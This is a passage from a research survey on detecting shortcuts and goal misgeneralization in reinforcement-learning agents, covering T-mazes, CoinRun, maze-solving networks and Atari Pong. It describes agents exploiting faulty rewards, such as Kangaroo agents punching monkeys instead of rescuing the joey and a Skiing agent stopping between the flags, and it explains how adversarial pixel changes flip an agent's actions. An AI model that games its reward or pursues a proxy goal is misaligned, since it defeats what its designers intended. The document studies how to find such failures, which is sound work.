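Volodin and colleagues automate the choice of intervention. Their program learns a causal model of the environment, then rewards an agent for producing situations that would contradict it. For example, if one feature raises another in the model, the agent earns reward for getting the first to its maximum while the second is at its minimum. A hand-written function supplies the list of features. Both methods remove the need to guess which feature is misleading, but someone still has to decide which features can vary.

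### States the agent would never meet

If the lamps have only one brightness and the goal is always fully to one side, only four combinations of g and c exist, and the mixed agent turns the correct way in all of them. The boundary at −1.5 corresponds to a state that this world cannot produce, so it is hard to call that boundary a flaw.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a useful way to sort test states:

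- *On-policy* states are those the agent meets by following its own policy from its usual start.
- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would reach from that start.
- *Unreachable* states make sense under the rules of the environment, but no policy reaches them from the usual start.

If someone pushes an agent across the corridor of a T-maze, for example, the agent is in an off-policy state. Witty and colleagues give an example of an unreachable state from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player fills in line segments by moving along them. They started the game with one segment already filled in, which never happens in training. Their agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten, even though the game was slightly closer to completion than a normal one.

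Witty and colleagues defend such tests by arguing that an agent can do well in familiar states just by having visited them all, whereas testing it in sensible but unreachable states shows whether it has learned something more general. They would not expect an agent to cope with arbitrary input, such as a screen of random pixels.

A mistake in a state the agent never meets can also point to mistakes in states it will meet. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that a policy trained only on states along the best route is likely to learn accidental correlations, such as one between the background colour and the correct action. A policy that has learned this correlation is unlikely to cope with new backgrounds. Training on more of the reachable states reduces the risk. The conflict state at the junction never occurred in training either, but it matters because someone may later move a lamp.

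The test shows what the agent does if the state arises, but the inspector still has to estimate how often it will. Records of normal runs won't show what the agent would do in that state. Déletang and colleagues point out that the analyst has to run new simulations from the point where an intervention forces a change the agent would never cause, such as lava appearing next to it. How often the state will arise depends on where people use the agent. If 2% of the junctions there have the wrong lamp lit, an agent that follows the lamp will fail at 2% of them, whatever its training score was.

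### Brittleness and shortcuts

An agent may also change its action in response to a meaningless change in its input. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change a model's output. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) finds such sensitivities in agents that play Atari games.

The junction agent can show how this differs from a shortcut. Suppose the agent that follows the goal also receives 10,000 extra inputs, the pixels of a camera image, each with a weight of +0.002 or −0.002. If every pixel changes by 0.06 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.002 × 0.06 = 0.012, which is negligible when the sum is 1. But someone who knows the signs of the weights can change every pixel by 0.06 in the harmful direction. The sum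 then drops by 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.06 = 1.2, and the agent turns the wrong way.

This agent is brittle, but it does not use a shortcut, because it gives the lamp no weight. The original agent with weights (0, 1) relies entirely on a shortcut, but it has no pixel inputs to disturb.

The difference matters when an inspector looks for the smallest change that flips an action. Suppose the agent that follows the lamp also has these 10,000 pixel inputs. To change its turn by dimming the lamp, the inspector must move c by 1, from +1 to 0. A carefully chosen pattern also changes the turn, but moves each pixel by only 0.05. A search that measures a change by the largest alteration to any one input will return the pixel pattern and miss the lamp.

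To avoid this, the inspector can change features that matter in the task, by amounts that could plausibly occur. Witty and colleagues distinguish their tests from adversarial attacks because they change the situation in the game, such as where an enemy stands, and not just the agent's perception of it, and because they don't choose the changes to cause failure.

Failure after a meaningful change does not by itself show that an agent uses a shortcut. When Witty and colleagues filled in line segments before the start, their agent mostly stood still. This shows that it could not handle the new situation, but does not identify a cue it was following instead. An agent that uses a shortcut should follow its cue predictably, as the junction agent turns towards the lit lamp whenever the lamp and the goal conflict. The cue should also have accompanied the goal in training, which the inspector can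 check in the training data. The size of the change does not determine whether the agent uses a shortcut, because a few pixels may be a distant lamp.

Correcting brittleness will not necessarily remove a shortcut either. The usual fix is to train on adversarial examples, and Korkmaz mentions a concern that this can make a network insensitive to changes that matter.

### Which rule the designers intended

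The position of the boundary shows that one agent follows the goal and another follows the lamp, but not which of them is right. If the lamp marks the safe exit and the designers wanted the agent to follow it, the weights (0, 1) are correct and (1, 0) are flawed. An agent that exploits a wrong reward or a faulty simulator can look competent for the same reason, as the Doom agent did.

An agent's choices can still reveal a great deal if the inspector knows the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain an accurate model of its environment. The inspector can extract this model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The inspector asks a robot to achieve either "the door opens more than k times in n presses" or "it opens at most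 k times", and the robot commits to one with its first move. As k rises, a competent robot switches from the first option to the second, and k/n at the switch estimates the probability. The switch is again a decision boundary, and here its position measures what the robot has learned about the door.

For an outcome with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

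where n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201.

The theorem requires the agent to be reasonably good at every goal of that length. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven ability by giving a separate guarantee for each transition. The method cannot work for agents that consider only the next step, since Richens and colleagues prove that even the best possible choices of such an agent reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities.

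The inspector may instead want to infer the agent's goal. Inferring a reward from an agent's choices in a known environment is called inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine the reward only from the best policy in each of several environments. At the junction, a reward for reaching the goal and a reward for reaching the lit lamp lead to the same choices as long as g = c, so the inspector can distinguish them only in an environment where g and c differ. Even then, the inspector learns which reward fits the agent's choices, which may not be the one its designers intended.

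Searching for high regret does not solve this problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the mazes that separate the two goals, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual cases. For example, the agent that loops in and out of the T-maze's goal may have no regret under its faulty reward, in which case the search would not favor the states where it misbehaves.

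The best available reply is to write down the intended rule before looking at the boundary. At the junction, the rule would be that moving the goal should change the agent's turn but changing the lamps should not. The inspector can then compare each boundary with the rule and will notice departures, even those that earn reward. This comparison will not expose an exploit like the one in Doom, where the agent's choices already fit the intended rule.

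## Experiments that separate cues the agent saw together in training

An inspector who finds no flaw in an ordinary trained agent cannot tell whether the agent is sound or the test was too weak. Several teams have therefore introduced a possible flaw deliberately, by making two features coincide throughout training. They know which shortcut the agent may have learned, and they then separate the features to see which one it follows.

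### The pill and the floor

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind separated floor type from pill position in a T-maze, where a reward pill lies at one end of the crossbar and the floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes with sand and the pill on the left, or grass and the pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations, so the floor gave it no clue to the pill's position. B serves as a control, because a test that showed B also relying on the floor would be faulty.

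The team put each agent in one of A's two training mazes and randomly decided whether to move the pill to the other end before the agent started. They also tried randomizing the floor. From 1,000 runs, they estimated two kinds of probability that look similar but measure different things.

Let T be the end the agent goes to, R the side the pill is on and F the floor. P(T = left | R = left) is the probability that the agent goes left in runs where the pill happens to be on the left. P(T = left | do(R = left)) is the probability that it goes left when someone intervenes, marked by "do", and puts the pill there. In A's training mazes, a hidden common cause determines both the pill's side and the floor, so a pill on the left always comes with sand. Placing the pill by hand cuts the link between that cause and the pill without changing the floor.

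Both probabilities are averages over the two floors, and they differ only in the weights:

watching: P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

placing: P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

The second line is called the adjustment formula. For example, an agent might always go left on sand and right on grass, wherever the pill is. When someone only watches it in the training mazes, sand has weight 1 whenever the pill is on the left, so the probability that the agent goes left is 1 × 1 = 1. When someone places the pill on the left, each floor has a weight of about one half, so the probability is about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent behaves the same way on each floor in both calculations.

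Agent A came out very close to this imaginary agent:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the team places the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the team places the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes to grass's usual side when the team sets the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
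| Goes to sand's usual side when the team sets the floor to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The study's text pairs sand with the left and its table pairs grass with the left, so one of them has the labels reversed. A follows the floor either way.)

A's two results with a placed pill, 0.536 and 0.473, add up to 1.009. An agent that ignores the pill goes left equally often wherever the pill is, so its two results must add up to exactly 1. A's total is so close to 1 that the pill's position seems to have almost no effect on which way A goes. The 0.996 that recurs in the table probably means no errors. The team's estimation method in effect adds one imaginary run for each outcome, so 250 correct runs out of 250 give 251/252, or 0.996.

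The adjustment formula only works if the analyst has recorded the floor, a feature that the team warns can be hard to identify. An analyst who can move the pill at random doesn't need the formula. They can count how often the agent still reaches the pill, which gives about one half for A without any data on the floor.

Déletang and colleagues also ran the push test on two agents, one with a memory layer and one without, in a T-maze with a cue at the start. In such a maze, an agent can keep track of the cue by staying on one side of the corridor. Without a push, both agents reached the correct end with a probability of at least 0.977. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but for the other agent the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.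 If the push had only confused that agent, it would have been right about half the time, so these much lower probabilities show that it was choosing by the nearest wall.

In a third experiment, an agent trained to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room succeeded there with probability 0.986. When the team moved the reward, the agent's success probability fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The researchers interpreted this as a decline with distance from the south, but west and east are equally far from it, so distance alone can't explain the results. The results show that the agent failed to learn the general task, but the test recorded only whether it collected the reward, not whether it went south when it failed.

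### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A program can generate any number of different levels, but in the original design the coin is always at the far right.

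In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels and compared the trained agent with a crude policy that chooses randomly among moves and jumps to the right. The crude policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. With so many levels, chance can't explain a gap of 3.63 percentage points. But the gap doesn't show that the coin attracts the agent, because an agent that has learned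 to avoid monsters survives longer and passes more coins.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their trained agents missed the coin less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin may therefore have had a weak influence, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that the agent "ignores the coin". Still, Armstrong and colleagues show an agent that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

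An agent that ignores the moved coin could still be following at least two other cues, the direction "right" or the wall at the end of the level. These also coincided in every training level, so Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

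The same experiment showed that an agent's internal estimates can be misleading about its goal. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to it. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would stop at the wall.

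In this game, Langosco and colleagues found much less of the problem when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed more variety in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese near the top-right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

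### Wrong goals and lost skills

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the agent, in a new setting, appears to pursue some other reward R′ instead of the intended reward R. An agent that runs expertly past the coin fits this definition, but one that falls into a pit does not.

"Appears to pursue" is vague, so they gave it a formal test. Take the path τ that the agent followed and compare two explanations of it. One is that an agent with some goal produced it. The other is that it came from a "device", meaning a fixed table of responses with no goal behind it. Each explanation gets an average probability:

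p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

where η is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths.

In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading straight to the old goal position. It gave 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. These results are sensible, but the paths came from a program the researchers wrote, not from trained networks. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, which is why the evidence from CoinRun consists of moved coins and permeable walls.

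An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In another of their tasks, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Keys were never a perfect proxy for reward in training, so an agent can pick up a cue that doesn't match the goal exactly.

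Armstrong and colleagues used CoinRun to test a repair. Their algorithm compares rewarded scenes from training with unlabelled scenes from the new levels and proposes two rewards that fit, which here corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looks at one example image for each and picks the intended one. An agent retrained on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and one that hedged between the two rewards, with no help from a person, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and one co-author work, so outsiders would find these figures hard to check. Even so, the design shows how one answer from a person can settle which reward was intended when the agent's training experience cannot.

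### Yellow lines and colour channels

In CoinRun, the two cues were an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also separated two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. This suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

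Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and ran them for over 10 million episodes to test that interpretation. They first noticed that the original test was an unfair comparison. Shrinking the agent's view from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line. So they redrew the objects in pure colours that survive the shrinking, and used small mazes without dead ends, where the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent then took about 40 minutes of GPU time, down from 40 hours.

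The researchers trained 100 agents to find the yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 mazes. Since an agent walking to one object steps on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line, and others still chose the gem. A preference for colour over shape can't explain why changing the line from red to green had this effect, because green is no closer to yellow than red is.

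The explanation is that a screen represents each pixel's colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, which the network receives as three separate images, or channels. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and the green channel, and a network can learn to find it in either. Suppose the network uses the green channel and the background is black. It can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to be following colour. When the line is green, it can detect both objects and may well go to the line, which has the familiar shape. A network that uses the red channel goes to the gem when the line is green, and may well go to the line when the line is red.

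To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels. An agent's preference between these two lines also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and the researchers suggest it may have learned the shape after all. The choice of channel is probably the main cause, but it isn't the only one.

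This matters for anyone who inspects decision boundaries, because the original cue-conflict test gave a correct result that was labelled wrongly. The agent's choice did change between a red line and a yellow gem, and an investigator could easily have reported that it "follows colour". Predictions based on that report about the agent's response to a green line would often have been wrong, because the network's decision depended on a feature other than the colour and shape a person sees in the picture.

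The result also limits what anyone can conclude from a single agent, because the training procedure was the same each time and only the seed determined which channel an agent used. In a further experiment with 512 agents trained to find a white line, one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 has an odd preference, an inspector who examines 100 agents has an 82% chance of missing it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model may not hold for the same model retrained with another seed. They also concede that their simplified maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything more general.

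### The mouse at the fork

The agents described so far mostly followed one cue or the other. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that can follow either. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

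The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and from the start to the corner overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. The mouse has to choose there, and the researchers can study which features of the maze change its choice. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

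The researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside its training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often. To improve on that baseline, they used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The junction agent's rule for weighing its goal and lamp has much the same form, but here the researchers fit the weights to a network's observed behaviour.

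They tried 11 features, mostly distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square. Six of them beat the baseline individually, but these six are tightly correlated. The walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, for example, have a correlation of 0.886. In such cases a regression can give a feature a large weight of either sign just to offset another feature. So the team repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the features whose weights never changed sign. Three survived:

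| Distance | Weight | Accuracy with this feature alone | Accuracy with only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, walking | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together, the three features predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. All three weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner or from the fork. Mini and colleagues trust the signs and their stability more than the sizes of the weights.

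A mouse that maximised its reward would care how many steps away the cheese is, because later rewards count for less. Once the number of steps is known, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese should make no difference, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If it does make a difference, the mouse is using visual closeness as a stand-in for a short walk. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Dropping straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers are more cautious about this feature than about walking distance.

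Walking distance is also hard to interpret, because the regression predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese, and the mouse picks its moves partly at random. If it kept to the right path with a probability of 0.98 at each step and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete a 10-step path 82% of the time and a 30-step path only 55% of the time, even if it had set out for the cheese in both cases. Path length could therefore predict failure without affecting the choice at the fork. Mini and colleagues tested the choice directly by editing a maze so that the walk to the cheese became longer while the straight-line distances stayed the same, then looking at the mouse's move probabilities at the decision square. The mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. They illustrate this with one pair of mazes and give no count, but the comparison isolates the choice from later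 random mistakes, which the regression on 5,239 runs cannot do.

An earlier account of the project shows how a regression can mislead. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in a post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reported four features that predicted the outcome with 83.3% accuracy, against a baseline of 69.1%. The fourth was the distance from the decision square to the corner. Its weight confused them because it had the opposite sign from the one they expected, so a greater distance predicted that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese. In the later analysis, this distance alone predicted the outcome less accurately than always guessing "cheese", and the team dropped it. The feature had fitted the data well but probably played no part in the mouse's decision.

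The post also shows that the mouse doesn't simply choose between two goals, cheese and corner. In some mazes it goes to neither. In one maze it detours four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. The boundary between going to the cheese and carrying on depends on where the cheese is, in a way that no simple trade-off between two fixed prizes would produce.

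Mini and colleagues checked whether the pattern was specific to one network by examining 13 networks, including the original, trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. Walking distance and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative weights in all 13. Straight-line distance from the fork had a weight that was negative in nine, zero in three and slightly positive in one, which is another reason to doubt its effect. Each regression used only about 550 mazes.

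They also intervened inside the network. In a layer about halfway through, they found that 11 of the 128 channels seemed to mark where the cheese is, and they replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they carry something else as well. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values by hand often sent the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must respond to the cheese too.

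### What a planted flaw can establish

Deliberately giving an agent a known flaw makes it possible to check whether a test can detect it. Agents A and B looked almost equally good to observers, but placing the pill by hand immediately revealed A's flaw without wrongly flagging B. This is strong evidence that intervention can find a flaw that observation misses, but one flawed agent and one sound agent are too few to estimate how often the method would be right. Later studies plant similar flaws to measure how well people spot them, or to see which cues affect a language model's use of tools.

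In each case, though, the researchers already knew which cues to separate. Déletang and colleagues had tied the floor to the pill themselves, so they knew that separating the two would be revealing. The history of CoinRun suggests that without such knowledge, even a simple test can be hard to think of. Cobbe and colleagues built the game to test generalization and published it in 2018 with the coin always on the right. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2021, making only a small change to the game, in work they describe as the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

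Researchers who plant a flaw can't be sure the agent will learn the one they intended. The yellow line was meant to test whether agents followed colour or shape, but the agents also differed in which colour channel they used. A researcher who scores an inspector against the intended flaw could therefore mark a correct answer as wrong.

These experiments also can't show how common shortcuts are. The researchers chose training conditions in which the wrong cue worked perfectly or nearly so, and more varied training data would make relying on such a cue less rewarding. But a cue that works less reliably in training may produce an agent like the mouse, which goes to the cheese in most mazes and so passes most tests that move the cheese.

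## Shortcuts found in agents that nobody built to be flawed

A researcher who plants a flaw in an agent knows which cues to separate when testing for it, but someone who trains an agent in the ordinary way can't test for a shortcut until something makes them suspect one. Identifying one such shortcut in the video game Pong took years. Several researchers came close to finding it before a team showed in 2024 that agents depended on it.

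### The opponent's paddle

Each Pong player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and +21. In the Atari version, the game controls the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball's height with a short delay, so an agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will usually be level with the ball too.

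Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, which they recorded every ten frames while a random player ran for 100,000 frames. Paddle positions span 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and estimating it from the opponent's paddle gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²) × 45, or about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent using this estimate would usually still hit the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle more reliable to watch.

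An early hint of such shortcuts came from a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of an input that most affect the agent's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat its opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map showed the agent attending to its own paddle and very little else, "not even the ball". The researchers took this to mean that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and didn't need to watch the ball from frame to frame.

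For *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), researchers wrote their own version of Pong with a choice of two opponents. One tracked the ball only while it was approaching and otherwise moved at random, and the other tracked it all the time. The researchers suspected that agents trained against the second opponent used its paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position, and would generalise poorly.

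A few months later, *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) reported that the opponent in the standard Atari game follows the ball, with a correlation of 0.84 in ten random games. But the problem it raised was that such an opponent seldom misses, so a beginner almost never scores and has little to learn from. The remedy was a small extra reward for every step the agent stayed in play.

Delfosse and colleagues call the opponent's behaviour "previously unknown", but *Learning Rules from Rewards* had already reported it. They added evidence that agents trained on the standard game rely on it. At the lower correlation, 0.84, the typical error would be about 24 pixels, and an agent steering by the paddle would miss most balls. The higher correlation comes from a random player's games. A trained agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent can't follow, so the correlation in its own games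 may well be lower.

### Agents that have to use named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by reading an agent's rule. They had built what they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities that people have named, such as the position of a ball. An ordinary Atari agent turns pixels directly into an action, but a SCoBot does it in steps:

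1. An object detector turns the last few frames into a list of objects, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these properties and relations.

The action selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A decision tree is then fitted to imitate it, so that anyone can follow the comparisons behind each move. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right in one state because its horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels. That threshold is part of a decision boundary, and distance from the flag is a feature that ought to matter. Across nine games, SCoBots did at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

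The Pong tree was less reassuring. In the state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and barely used the ball's position. They looked closely at how the opponent moves only after seeing this. They weren't searching for this flaw, but the paddle distance appeared explicitly in the tree, where a person could see it and question it.

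A SCoBot can only use the quantities it receives, so its tree cannot reveal reliance on anything else, such as the single colour channel that some of the maze agents used. These experiments also used a detector that was close to perfect, because it read the objects from the game's memory. With simulated errors (5% of objects missed and positions off by a few pixels), the neural version of the agents learned about as well as without them in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes later agents of this kind, whose detectors learned to find objects without human labels.

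### Hiding the opponent

The tree describes a SCoBot, and a pixel agent might play Pong quite differently. To check, Delfosse and colleagues tested both kinds of agent, trained on the normal game, with the opponent invisible but still playing. Both fell to about the level of a random player, which averages −20.7. The pixel agents had averaged 16.4 in the normal game, so their score dropped by about 37 points on a 42-point scale. Yet their saliency maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, as a sound player's would. Saliency maps show which parts of the image an agent is sensitive to, but not how it uses them, and whether the maps are reliable is a separate question.

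A drop this large shows that the agents needed to see the opponent. It doesn't quite show that they used its height to estimate the ball's, because a screen with one paddle missing is also unlike anything in training. The researchers partly addressed this with a second test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. Scores still fell, even though every object was in an ordinary place. A more direct test would fix the ball's path, set the opponent's paddle at different heights and record where the agent goes. The agent should follow the paddle only if it is using the shortcut.

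The researchers removed the shortcut by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 in the normal game, against 17.2 for those that could see the opponent, so the shortcut had not improved scores. They also play well when the opponent is invisible, as expected, since their input is the same either way. Rewarding the agent for staying level with the ball also kept it from relying on the opponent. This made learning faster, because a beginner then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of about every 2,230.

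SCoBots exposed problems in two other games, where the rewards were at fault:

| Average score | Pong | Kangaroo | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | 790 | −23,004 |
| SCoBot, no human guidance | 17.2 | 2,777 | −23,004 |
| SCoBot, with human guidance | 17.5 | 4,050 | −6,530 |
| Random player | −20.7 | 52 | −17,098 |
| Human | 14.6 | 3,035 | −4,336 |

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The unguided SCoBot's score is close to a human's even though it doesn't complete the level. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, their agents finished the level every time.

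Repairs need inspecting too, as the game Skiing shows. The game gives most of its reward at the end of the run, and unguided agents did worse than random players. The researchers first added a reward for being close to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. It got down the slope, with a score near the human level, only after they also rewarded speed.

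### Whether normal play can reveal the shortcut

The decision tree and the invisible opponent both exposed the Pong shortcut, so "undetectable", as Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) call it in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, is too strong. They have in mind an observer who has no reason to be suspicious, because the agent reaches the maximum score, chooses the right action, and produces a sensible-looking saliency map.

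Even records of normal play contain some evidence, since the opponent's paddle lags slightly behind the ball. An inspector could collect the moments when their heights differ and see which one the agent follows, much as the researchers did with the mouse and the cheese. But the two cues rarely disagree. In an ordinary linear regression, estimating the weights of two cues with a correlation of 0.996 takes about 1 / (1 − 0.996²), or 125, times as many observations as estimating the weights of two uncorrelated cues equally well. Atari frames are easy to collect in such numbers, but an inspector would first need to think of the opponent's paddle as a possible cue.

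Dillies and colleagues propose addressing the problem by learning the game's causal rules. Their program, COMET, records the game's memory during play and searches for short formulas that predict how each value changes. For example, it might find that the ball's on-screen height equals one memory value minus 14, and that this memory value grows at each step by another value, the ball's vertical speed. It repeats the search for every new value that appears in a formula, and a language model then labels what each value means. An agent with the correct rules could work out that the ball's path towards it doesn't depend on the opponent's paddle, and would not be misled if the opponent began to move differently.

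When the team ran COMET on about 8,000 steps of human play, it made the same kind of mistake as the agents. It produced the rule that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed, which is true most of the time. In fact, the opponent moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. The search favors simple formulas, and the wrong one was simpler. Dillies and colleagues suggest that the program could change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's motion changes as the formula predicts. They made some changes of this kind themselves to check the extracted rules, but had not yet built this step into the program. They also don't report training an agent on the rules, so the repair is still a proposal.

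### Easier games and lower scores

If hiding a paddle can ruin a Pong agent, other games may have similar weaknesses that nobody has guessed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) looked for them by making games simpler. It covers 17 Atari games and six deep reinforcement learning algorithms, with agents trained on the original games and tested without further practice on about 30 variations. Scores often fell heavily on the easier versions, while people coped with them. (The paper gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and the number of human participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, so its exact sample is unclear.)

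Simplifying a game is a clever way to search for shortcuts because the inspector doesn't need to identify the misleading cue in advance. A competent player should do at least as well in an easier game, so a drop in score is a reason to look further, whereas a drop in a harder game proves little because people struggle too. However, a simplification can also remove ways to earn points. One variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys, which earn the player points when punched, so even a sound agent that punches a few on its way up could score less without playing worse.

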